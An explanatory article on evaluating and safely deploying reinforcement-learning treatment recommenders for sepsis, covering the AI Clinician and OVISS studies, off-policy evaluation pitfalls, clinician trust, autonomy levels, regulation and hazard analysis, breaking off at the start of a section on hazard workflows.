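# Assuring a reinforcement-learning treatment recommender before clinical use: expert review, clinician trust and staged deployment

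## Learned treatment recommenders and why a good retrospective score is not enough

A treatment recommender is software that suggests a treatment or dose for an individual patient and leaves the decision to a clinician. Some recommenders follow rules that experts wrote. Others learn from the records of past patients by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program searches for the course of action that earns the highest total reward over time. The point of building a learned recommender is that it can depart from ordinary practice, but this also makes it hard to approve, because hospital records don't show how a patient would have fared on a dose that nobody gave. A program that reads X-rays is easier to check because developers can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses.

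Most of the evidence on this problem comes from intensive care, especially the treatment of sepsis. A team from Imperial College London and several American institutions published the best-known system, the AI Clinician, in 2018. It suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that constrict blood vessels to raise blood pressure. On the records of past patients, it scored far above the doctors who had treated them.

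### Sepsis and its two disputed treatments

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that follows a severe infection. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that it causes more than 270,000 deaths a year in the United States. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood vessels relax, blood pressure falls and the organs no longer receive enough blood. Besides treating the infection, clinicians restore circulation with intravenous fluid, which fills the vessels, and with vasopressors, usually starting with norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline). They adjust both according to the mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, and commonly aim to keep it at 65 mm Hg or above.

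Too much of either treatment does harm. Excess fluid collects in the lungs and other tissues, and high doses of norepinephrine can disturb the heart's rhythm or deprive its muscle of blood. A patient who gets less of one treatment often needs more of the other, and doctors disagree on the balance. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, cite evidence that current dosing is suboptimal and probably harms some patients, and that early low-dose vasopressors may help patients avoid excess fluid.

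The timing of a second vasopressor is just as unsettled. Guidelines suggest adding the hormone vasopressin once norepinephrine passes roughly 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min), according to the review *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. Practice varies. Kalimouttou and colleagues found that doctors added vasopressin for nearly half of patients already on norepinephrine at one Boston hospital, and for about a fifth across a sample of 208 American hospitals. The patients also differed, so habit may not explain the whole gap. A learning program needs this kind of variation, because it would have nothing to compare if every doctor gave the same dose.

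### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Reinforcement learning requires a designer to specify the situations that can arise (states), the choices open in each (actions) and a score for the outcome (the reward). The program returns a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action.

Komorowski and colleagues drew their training data from 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis to one Boston teaching hospital, recorded in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. They divided each patient's record, which covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, into 4-hour steps. For each step they recorded 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and the treatments given. A clustering algorithm sorted these 4-hour snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group served as one state.

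The team defined 25 possible actions by combining five levels of total fluid over four hours with five levels of the highest vasopressor dose in that period. For each treatment, the levels were none and the four quartiles of the doses that doctors had given. The top levels began above 530 ml of fluid per four hours and above 0.45 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, given only at the end of the record. A discount factor of 0.99 per step made a late death count nearly as heavily as an early one.

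On 80% of the admissions, the researchers counted how often patients in state *s* who received dose *a* moved to each other state. From these frequencies they computed Q(*s*, *a*), the expected reward from giving dose *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. The algorithm, policy iteration, starts from a random policy, computes Q, switches every state to the dose with the highest Q, and repeats until the policy stops changing. As a precaution, the team limited the choice to doses that clinicians had used fairly often and dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

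They built 500 such models from different clusterings, kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on the remaining 20% of the data, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. The estimated value of its policy on those admissions was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients had been on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the model's suggestions.

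With +100 for survival and −100 for death, and ignoring the discount, a value of *v* corresponds to a mortality of (100 − *v*)/200. Those values therefore imply mortality of about 22% for the doctors and 8% for the policy. Accounting for the discount would lower both figures. Taken literally, they mean that better doses of two long-familiar treatments would have prevented nearly two-thirds of the deaths. Yet Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments for the disease had uniformly failed to reduce mortality. An effect that large is a reason to check the estimator first. Imperial's news story, by Wighton, was headlined *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, while the paper called for prospective evaluation in clinical trials.

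### Estimating the value of a policy that nobody followed

Nobody had treated a patient by the AI Clinician's policy, so the figure of 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation: estimating from records of past care how patients would have fared under a different policy. The usual technique, importance weighting, looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done, and counts each of them more heavily to stand in for all those whose doctors did something else. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, write the weight of one patient's record as a product over its steps, and the estimate as a weighted average of outcomes:

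*w* = ∏ π(*a* | *s*) / β(*a* | *s*)  and  V = Σ *wG* / Σ *w*

Here π is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded dose, β is the probability that clinicians give it, and *G* is the patient's final reward.

Suppose the policy always recommends a single dose, and clinicians choose that dose with probability 0.3 at each of five steps. The chance that a record matches the policy at all five steps is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and each matching record has a weight of 1/0.3⁵, about 411. Every other record has a weight of zero, so ten thousand patients yield about 24 usable records. If the reward is ±100, one death more or fewer among those 24 shifts the estimate by about 8 points, and a difference of three or four deaths would account for the difference between 56.9 and 84.5.

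Longer records make matters worse unless agreement is very high, as the same arithmetic shows for the AI Clinician's maximum of 18 steps.

| Steps | Chance of agreement at each step | Records that match throughout | Weight of each | Usable patients in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.24% | 411 | 24 |
| 18 | 0.3 | about 4 in 10 billion | 2.6 billion | none |
| 18 | 0.7 | 0.16% | 614 | 16 |
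| 18 | 0.9 | 15% | 6.7 | 1,501 |

To address this difficulty, Komorowski and colleagues softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it chose its recommended dose 99% of the time and any other dose the remaining 1%. This keeps every record's weight above zero, but the gain is small. If the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other doses, a single departure from the recommended dose cuts a record's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal.

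The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², is a standard measure of how much uneven weights reduce the usable data. For 24 records of equal weight it equals 24. If one record weighs ten times as much as each of the others, it falls to about 9, and that one patient carries about 30% of the total weight. A bootstrap confidence interval offers limited protection because it resamples the same records and cannot add patients they lack. The clinicians' probabilities β must also be estimated, since doctors don't record how likely they were to choose a different treatment. When the AI Clinician team held the policy fixed and re-estimated the clinicians' behaviour 500 times, the policy's lower bound stayed above the clinicians' upper bound in only 66.4% of cases.

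The method can favour bad policies systematically, as well as by chance in small samples. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so their records disagree with the policy and receive weights near zero. Most of the deaths are in those records, so these deaths barely count in the average and the policy gets a high score. For this reason, the study did not use statistical off-policy evaluation.

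Other teams have found the scores unstable even among reasonable policies. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset and found that the algorithms' performance changed significantly with the choice of metric and the definitions of states, actions and rewards. They also criticize published work for often omitting naive baselines, which would show whether a sophisticated policy beats a trivial one. A thesis on vasopressor policies, *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, compared importance weighting with fitted Q-evaluation, an estimator that trains a second model to predict the policy's reward. Three learning methods all produced clinically plausible policies, but the estimates varied substantially and their confidence intervals overlapped, so adding a second estimator did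 not settle which policy was best.

### Did patients do better when their doctors agreed with the model?

The AI Clinician paper also made an argument that does not depend on importance weights. In the test hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the suggested ones, and it rose as doses moved further above or below them. This looks like a natural experiment in which some doctors unknowingly followed the model and their patients died less often.

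This comparison can be confounded, because something other than the dose, most obviously severity of illness, may influence both the agreement and the outcome. Suppose there are 800 mildly ill patients with a mortality of 5% and 200 severely ill patients with a mortality of 40%, and following the model makes no difference to anyone. The doctor's dose matches the model's in 80% of the mild cases, which are simple, but in only 20% of the severe cases, which are contested. The matched group then contains 640 mild and 40 severe patients, with a mortality of 7%. The unmatched group contains 160 of each, with a mortality of 22.5%. Agreement appears to cut deaths by two-thirds, but the difference is entirely due to severity.

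Figures in the AI Clinician paper suggest that its matched group leaned towards less ill patients. Patients received close to the suggested vasopressor dose 58% of the time. They received no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the policy recommended none 70% of the time, so both doses must have been zero at least 53% of the time. If two zeros count as a match, as the definition implies, then at least nine-tenths of the agreement on vasopressors comes from times when doctors gave none and the policy recommended none. Patients who do not need vasopressors are less likely to die, with or without the model.

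*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), which uses sepsis as its running example, points out that a model of fluids and vasopressors treats them as the only treatments under anyone's control, although the patient may be receiving others. A doctor who doses fluids and vasopressors well may also give antibiotics early, and the analysis would then attribute the benefit of the early antibiotics to the dosing.

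Decisions to stop treatment distort the record in a different way. When a family and a medical team agree that further care is futile, the vasopressors are stopped and the patient dies. A program could learn from such cases to stop vasopressors in very ill patients. To guard against this, Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients who had received vasopressors, whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the data, and who died within the next 24 hours. This is a sensible proxy for withdrawal of treatment, but it misses patients whose families declined vasopressors from the start.

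The main critique of the system is *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter et al., 2019). One of its objections, as Sun and Tang report it, is that 4-hour steps may miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises another criticism from 2019. In the sickest patients, common treatments have consistently poor results simply because those patients often die, while a rare treatment may show a high value by chance. An algorithm that always picks the highest value will then pick the rare treatment. A minimum of five observations gives little protection against this error. If half the patients in a given state die on any dose, and doctors have tried each of the 25 doses five times, the odds are better than even that all five patients survived on at least one dose.

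*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) responds to criticism of the AI Clinician. It argues that importance weighting permits little inference where the doctor and the policy disagree, whichever of them was right. It reports no sign that the policy favours the least sick patients or depends on impossible leaps from severe to healthy states. It also acknowledges that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that the estimator used may be biased.

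They are right that disagreement alone does not count against either side. But the most information is lost for patients whose recommended treatment departs from usual practice, which is when a doctor would want to know whether to follow the policy.

### Vasopressin timing: a stronger study with the same limit

The OVISS study (Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock) by Kalimouttou and colleagues shows how much careful work on past records can achieve. It developed a rule for one yes-or-no decision, whether a patient already on norepinephrine should start vasopressin now. The team trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, in 1-hour steps for up to 120 hours. The reward combined hospital mortality with changes in blood pressure, lactate (a marker of poor circulation), organ failure score and norepinephrine dose. The team then tested the rule on 628 more Californian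 patients and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the country.

The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients in the outside hospitals, compared with the 31% whose doctors started it. It would also have started earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min rather than 0.37. Using importance weighting, the rule scored an estimated 31 points higher than the doctors (95% confidence interval 15 to 52), although in the small Californian test set the interval ran from −48 to 129.

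For the main comparison, the researchers adjusted for severity as it changed hour by hour, which the AI Clinician's dose-matching analysis had not done. They weighted patients so that those treated in line with the rule resembled the others on the recorded variables. In hours when care agreed with the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate passes 4 mmol/L, performed worse than the doctors' own decisions.

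The adjustment can only account for what the records contain. The study lists the source of the infection and the time it took to control that source among the factors that could not be measured. It also reports an E-value, the strength that a hidden factor would need in order to explain the whole result. Because death was common in these patients, the standard method first converts the odds ratio into an approximate risk ratio, √(1/0.81) = 1.11, and then computes 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46. A hidden factor could therefore explain the result if it raised or lowered both the risk of death and the chance of rule-like care about 1.5-fold. By the same formula, a change of about 1.27-fold in both would bring the edge of the confidence interval to "no effect". Effects of that size are plausible in septic shock, where a delay in draining an abscess can decide the outcome.

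The team also ran falsification tests, which look for effects that should not exist. Agreement with the rule had no significant association with dying in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. This is a weak test of confounding by severity, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in an odd hour than in an even one. An arbitrary rule, "start vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock", also showed no benefit, which is more reassuring. But the main finding depended on choices that the researchers could reasonably have made differently. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval that included 1. The association also lost statistical significance with 2-hour steps, or with equal weights on the parts of the reward.

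Randomised trials of vasopressin offer an outside check. VASST, the largest one at issue, assigned 778 patients to norepinephrine alone or with vasopressin and found no survival benefit overall. Among the less severe cases, 90-day mortality was 35.8% with vasopressin and 46.1% without. This fits the idea of starting early, but a subgroup result like this is suggestive at best. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians appraising such studies, compares OVISS with the pooled trials, in which the risk ratio for death was 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), and advises caution because the benefit in OVISS is larger than the trials would suggest. The two results are compatible, since the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 is a risk ratio of roughly 0.90 here, inside the trials' interval, and those trials mostly tested whether to give vasopressin rather than when.

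Kalimouttou and colleagues asked for randomised trials before any use at the bedside, but the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* already cites the OVISS dose as a reason to consider starting vasopressin earlier. The VASSPR trial tests the timing question without a learned model. Under its protocol, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, hospitals start vasopressin at a threshold of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min, both within usual practice.

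### What 4-hour steps do to the data

Confounding arises from information missing from the records, but researchers can also lose recorded detail by grouping the data into coarse time steps. Sun and Tang show that most sepsis models took their 4-hour step from the AI Clinician, and that nearly all later work kept it without testing alternatives. They compared 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-hour steps and found some advantage for the finer ones, though the ranking changed with the learning set-up, and they had to judge it by off-policy evaluation.

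Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied insulin rather than sepsis and avoided that circle by using a simulator, where a policy can be run. They first examined real intensive care records for cases where a nurse or doctor had changed the insulin rate after an abnormal glucose reading, typically within 15 minutes. Researchers who group data into fixed windows often pair each treatment with measurements from the previous window, to keep future data out of the model's input. But if a high reading and the response to it fall into the same window, their order is reversed, and the high glucose seems to result from the increase in insulin. This happened to more than 70% of such pairs.

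The researchers next generated treatment data from 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, with decisions at irregular times. They used a simulator that American regulators accept in place of animal studies. They trained three algorithms on the original data and on resampled copies, then let the policies treat virtual patients. Policies trained on 4-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician that produced the data, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original data. On the resampled data, fitted Q-evaluation had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions on the original data were reasonably accurate.

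The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis. The virtual patients are simpler than real ones, and the intervals between decisions were random, whereas a real clinician returns sooner to a patient who is getting worse. But the check would fail in the same way, because a retrospective evaluation on distorted data shares the distortion and cannot reveal it. Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026, of which 43 had resampled their data and 45 had relied on retrospective evaluation alone.

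Another approach is to test whether a policy behaves sensibly instead of estimating its score. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that the standard metrics, including fitted Q-evaluation, cannot detect whether a policy respects clinical principles. It proposes altering a patient's recorded physiology in controlled ways and comparing the policy's response with sepsis guidelines. This audit can expose a dangerous policy without estimating survival, but it cannot show that unusual advice is good.

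Assurance therefore needs several kinds of evidence, gathered in an order that keeps untested advice away from patients. Developers first state which patients, decision and clinician the system is intended for. They also identify the hazards that wrong advice could create, a step that led to a safety-constrained version of the AI Clinician. Clinicians then review the policy's recommendations on real or simulated cases. Researchers measure how much clinicians trust and rely on the system, and use simulation to test whether clinicians catch unsafe advice. The next stage is silent evaluation, in which the system runs on live patient data but the treating team sees none of its output. The advice appears at the bedside only after this stage, a sequence the AI Clinician's hospital studies followed. Controlled trials then compare the outcomes of patients treated with and without the system, and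 monitoring continues while the system is in use.

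## Setting the intended use and the evidence it requires

In an intended-use statement, the developer specifies which patients the recommender is for, who uses it, which decision it informs, how often it gives advice and who acts on that advice. These details determine which cases reviewers should examine and which patients a trial must enrol, and regulators judge a product largely by what its maker intends it to do. "For use in sepsis" is too vague, because the same policy could advise a consultant once a day or control an infusion pump all night.

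*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a reporting card whose "decision context" entry can serve as a template. The entry covers the decision maker, the affected population, how often decisions recur and over what period, the available actions, and whether the system advises or acts alone. Zhao adds two points that developers can easily miss: an order in the record doesn't prove that the patient received the drug, and developers need to state how the model represents the other treatments clinicians are giving.

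### Where dosing advice enters intensive care

The intended-use statement has to fit the way clinicians already divide the work. *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with intensive care doctors and nurses at three London hospitals about the AI Clinician. The pilot was small, with nine participants according to the abstract and eight according to the methods, and its treatment exercise used a single patient. It is therefore better evidence of how the work is organised than of how clinicians in general would respond.

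In the hospitals that Micocci and colleagues studied, doctors and nurses share the choice of dose. Doctors set the prescription and revise the plan on ward rounds. Experienced nurses adjust the vasopressor within the prescribed range, watch the patient and alert the doctors to problems. The participants described the targets as unclear, including the best arterial pressure to aim for.

A suggested vasopressor dose could inform either the range a doctor prescribes or the nurse's next adjustment within that range. The AI Clinician works in 4-hour steps, so it fits the doctor's periodic review better and has little basis for advising a nurse who may change the infusion several times an hour.

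For the treatment exercise, the researchers used the records of a 45-year-old woman who weighed 146 kg, had needed a ventilator and received kidney replacement therapy. They showed participants her data at 4, 7 and 10 hours, asked how they would treat her, and then revealed the AI Clinician's advice. Her clinicians had given a vasopressor dose of 0.20 at all three points, while the system suggested 0.01, 0.07 and 0.05. It also suggested about six times as much fluid as she had received at 4 hours, and roughly twice as much at 7 and 10 hours.

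By 7 hours the patient's mean arterial pressure was 99 mm Hg, far above the usual target of 65, so a lower vasopressor dose was easy to defend. The extra fluid was harder to justify because she was passing very little urine. Two of the three nurses whose reactions the paper describes disagreed with the fluid advice, one because of the risk of overload. The third accepted the reasoning for the fluid but could not see why the system kept a small vasopressor dose running after her pressure had reached the target.

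A first-year doctor said they would follow the system at night only if its advice was sensible and matched their own view, and they would rather have a colleague's second opinion. If most junior doctors felt this way, the system would mainly confirm decisions they had already made, and patients would gain little from advice that differed from ordinary practice. An intended-use statement that includes junior doctors should therefore name the person they call when they disagree with the system.

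### A worked statement for sepsis dosing

The following example draws on the AI Clinician's design and the London interviews. It is not the wording of any existing product.

> The software suggests a total volume of intravenous fluid and a maximum vasopressor dose for the next four hours. It is for adults with sepsis in an intensive care unit, within two days of onset. The user, an intensive care doctor authorised to change the prescription, reviews the suggestion at the bedside no more than once every four hours. A junior doctor discusses any change with a senior colleague first. Nurses continue to adjust treatment within the prescribed range. The software does not control pumps, place orders or raise alarms. Each suggestion expires after four hours, or at once if mean arterial pressure falls below 65 mm Hg.

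The expiry rule keeps a doctor from acting on a suggestion that no longer fits the patient's condition. The time limit is based on the 72-hour span of the training records. The statement also needs exclusions, each with a reason that a reviewer can check.

| Excluded patients | Reason |
|---|---|
| Under 18 | The training data came from adults. |
| On general wards | These wards do not give vasopressors. |
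| With a heart condition that makes vasopressors unsuitable | The software could recommend a drug that the patient should not have. |
| With a plan to limit or withdraw treatment | Survival is no longer the main goal, and past records may associate stopping vasopressors with such patients. |
| On kidney replacement therapy | The machine removes fluid, and the policy does not control how much. |
| In cardiac arrest or with sudden major bleeding | The team has no time to review the advice. |
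| With missing or outdated blood pressure or laboratory results | The software may assign the patient to the wrong state. |

The ward and heart-condition exclusions follow from the interviews by Micocci and colleagues. The kidney exclusion is cautious, and a developer could remove it after further testing. Some of the exclusions are hard to check automatically. For example, software may miss a plan to limit treatment that a doctor recorded only in free text. The user would then have to confirm eligibility before the software displayed a dose.

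Zhao warns against enforcing hard exclusions only through large penalties in the reward, because the algorithm can accept a penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere. A separate check that blocks the recommendation is safer. However, exclusions can remove the patients whose treatment is most uncertain, who may have the most to gain from better dosing. A developer can start with a narrow group and widen it as evidence accumulates, but results from the narrow group do not justify use in the wider one.

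### Five levels of autonomy

The worked statement leaves every action to a clinician. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) places this arrangement on a scale from no AI to complete automation. Several members of the AI Clinician team wrote the paper, which uses drug dosing as one of its examples.

| Level | What happens in drug dosing | Who makes the final decision |
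|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clinicians provide standard care without AI. | Human |
| 1 | The system displays a recommendation, which clinicians may ignore. | Human |
| 2 | The system changes doses while a doctor continually checks. | Human |
| 3 | The system changes doses without constant supervision and calls for help when it is uncertain. | AI |
| 4 | The system changes doses with no human backup. | AI |

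Festor and colleagues also assign responsibility to whoever makes the final decision. This is awkward at levels 3 and 4 because software cannot be held responsible for a patient's death, so a manufacturer or hospital would have to be. They consider level 4 unrealistic for drug dosing at present and question whether it would ever be desirable.

The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is less clear than the table suggests. Festor and colleagues place a system at level 2 even when a human gives the recommended drug, provided that an expert continuously reviews the output. A level 1 system could therefore become a level 2 system, with no change to its software, if nurses began giving the suggested dose by default. A practical test is whether the dose changes when nobody responds. It does at level 2, whereas the existing prescription continues at level 1.

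They describe the requirements at level 1 as "quite low", because the team can work without the system and a malfunction should have little effect on the team's decisions. This assumes that clinicians recognise bad advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), draws attention to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. A clinician may follow incorrect advice, or fail to act because no prompt appeared. The FDA notes that the bias is stronger in urgent situations.

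How often patients receive harmful treatment depends on how much of the system's harmful advice clinicians catch. Suppose, for illustration, that the system makes six recommendations a day and 2% are harmful. If clinicians followed all of them, a patient would receive harmful treatment about once every 8 days. If clinicians caught 80% of the harmful recommendations, this would happen about once every 42 days. Developers therefore have to measure how well clinicians catch errors before they can count this ability as a safeguard.

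The scale also leaves out who sets the goal. In one kind of automated anaesthesia, the anaesthetist chooses a target drug concentration and the machine adjusts the flow to reach it. The machine acts directly on the patient, but staff can compare its performance with the target at any moment. The AI Clinician only gives advice, yet no clinician specifies the blood pressure or fluid balance it should aim for. Festor and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning systems that could intervene on patients should count as autonomous for this reason.

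### Why riskier actions need more evidence

Zhao argues that the evidence required before use should be stronger the faster an action takes effect and the harder it is to reverse. Staff have less time to notice a mistake when a drug acts quickly, and they may notice it too late if they cannot undo the drug's effects. In either case, developers can rely less on mistakes being corrected afterwards.

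The two sepsis treatments differ in how quickly their effects can be reversed. Norepinephrine acts within minutes and wears off within minutes of stopping, although an organ that has gone without blood may not recover. Clinicians cannot quickly remove a litre of fluid. Festor and colleagues point out that a large volume may improve circulation for a while but still raise the risk of kidney failure later. A study that follows blood pressure for an hour could therefore catch many errors in norepinephrine dosing but miss serious harm from fluid. The developer should set separate evidence requirements for norepinephrine and fluid recommendations.

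The FDA is considering a similar principle for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an August 2026 discussion paper ranks risk by how independently a device acts and how severe the harm from a wrong output could be. The discussion paper invites comment and sets no rules, and it does not cover dosing policies like the AI Clinician's.

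### Zhao's evidence ladder

Zhao sorts the evidence for healthcare reinforcement learning into six levels, each of which depends on the ones below. The last column of this table applies these levels to the 2018 AI Clinician paper.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence | The 2018 AI Clinician paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model represent the clinical decision faithfully? | Stakeholder review; reasons for the states, actions and reward | 4-hour steps, which critics dispute |
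| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Checks for coverage, confounding, missing data and changes over time | Probable confounding by severity |
| Estimation | Would the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimators, measures of uncertainty and baselines | Estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for doctors |
| Stress testing | Does performance survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, sensitivity analyses and worst-case tests | Data from 128 other hospitals; some tests of sensitivity |
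| Prospective study | Does the system help in real clinical work? | Silent trials, randomisation and controlled rollout | None |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after introduction? | Monitoring, response to change, repeat audits and governance | None |

The ladder's most useful feature is that it separates identification from estimation. Neither a narrow confidence interval nor a second estimator that uses the same records can rule out confounding. Zhao therefore treats agreement between estimators as a diagnostic check, and wants researchers to examine the data's coverage and their causal assumptions before they optimise a policy.

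Zhao also emphasises that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore advice. A prospective study therefore tests the combined behaviour of the software and its users, which could be better or worse than the policy alone. This is another reason to specify the user and the timing at the start, since a result from consultants on a morning round may not apply to junior doctors at night.

The ladder is incomplete as a guide to approval. It has no separate steps for hazard analysis or for clinicians' review of individual recommendations. It comes from a narrative review by one author, who followed references from earlier surveys and guidelines and did not attempt an exhaustive search. The review sets no pass marks, and it says that riskier actions need more evidence but not how much more. It also does not test whether systems that move up the ladder are safer.

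The prospective rung also combines silent trials with controlled rollout, although only the rollout exposes patients to the advice. Zhao's reporting card is more precise, with authors naming the highest of six successive stages they reached: retrospective analysis, external validation, silent deployment, assisted use, randomised evaluation or monitored operation. The 2018 AI Clinician paper reached external validation, and a hospital would still need evidence from the next three stages before routine use.

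### When American law treats the software as a device

In the United States, the developer first has to establish whether the software is legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from that definition. The FDA gives its current, non-binding interpretation in the guidance of 29 January 2026. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet all four of these conditions:

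- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitoring equipment.
- It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians use in patient care.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not issue a specific treatment output or directive.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

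A sepsis dosing policy would probably fail several of the criteria for excluding decision support software from device regulation. The FDA generally accepts separate vital signs from individual clinical encounters as medical information, but it classes software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to detect deterioration as a device. Intensive care data are much closer to the hourly readings.

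A single suggested dose is also a specific treatment output. The FDA contrasts this with software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood results to offer several options for intravenous fluid, which can qualify for the exclusion if the clinician can review the reasoning behind them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the January revision softens the FDA's stance on single recommendations but keeps the same overall approach. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. This policy would rarely cover a sepsis recommender, which chooses among doses on which doctors disagree.

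A ranked list of doses might solve that problem, but the developer would still have to meet the condition on independent review. The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine its basis, and it lists sepsis alarms among its examples of devices. The guidance does not specify how many minutes would be enough. At a public briefing in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that an acute-care setting alone does not make software a device. A developer might argue that a four-hourly review of a stable patient leaves enough time, but would struggle to argue this for a suggestion made while blood pressure is falling.

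Opacity is the other difficulty. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, data and validation, along with the patient's own information and any missing inputs. It also considers an explanation of how the software applied its logic to that patient helpful to the clinician. In one FDA example, a tool trained on 100,000 mammography cases from 10 sites remains a device because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, its dataset details or the variables that influenced its recommendation.

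The AI Clinician's developers could disclose its input variables and the group of past patients it matched to the current one. A doctor would then know where the suggestion came from, but could not judge at the bedside whether confounding had distorted it. The FDA says developers may need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis of the advice, but it does not require a particular explanation technique.

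Software that fails these conditions is not prohibited, but it must meet the FDA's device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. A dosing policy has few close precedents. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* notes that the healthcare AI systems already approved mainly replicate predictive tasks that people perform, such as classifying skin lesions.

### European and British requirements

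The European Union classifies decision software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Advice on vasopressors in septic shock would plausibly fall into class III. Independent bodies assess products in all three classes, so a developer could not avoid outside scrutiny by making the policy easier to explain.

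The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices subject to independent assessment. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, guard against automation bias and override them. An opaque policy could meet these requirements, but only if doctors had some way to judge when to override it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, which took effect that month, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

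In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that its manufacturer intends for use in treatment. The National Health Service in England also applies two clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Each requires a hazard log and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Neither standard requires an explainable algorithm, but a manufacturer that cannot explain why its policy recommended a dose must still identify how that dose could harm a patient and show what would prevent that harm.

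## Identifying hazards and turning them into safety requirements

A hazard is a situation that can lead to patient harm, such as untreated low blood pressure. Hazard analysis works back from such situations to their possible causes, one of which may be a bad recommendation. It doesn't require knowing the best dose, because doctors who disagree about how much fluid a patient should receive can still agree that a patient with collapsing blood pressure needs some treatment. A developer can then test whether a policy recommends treatment for such patients.

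The team models the clinical workflow, lists the hazards, writes testable requirements, tests the policy, changes it and records the evidence in a safety case. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) applied these steps to one hazard, a sudden change in vasopressor dose. Instead of the AI Clinician, they used a neural network policy trained on the same Boston database, with a similar choice of 25 doses.

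### From the workflow to a list of hazards

In Jia and colleagues' workflow, a doctor first chooses the doses, then sees the software's suggestion and makes the final decision, and nurses give the drugs. Most advisory systems show their suggestion first. The researchers reversed the order so that a pilot study could measure how much the suggestion changes doctors' choices.

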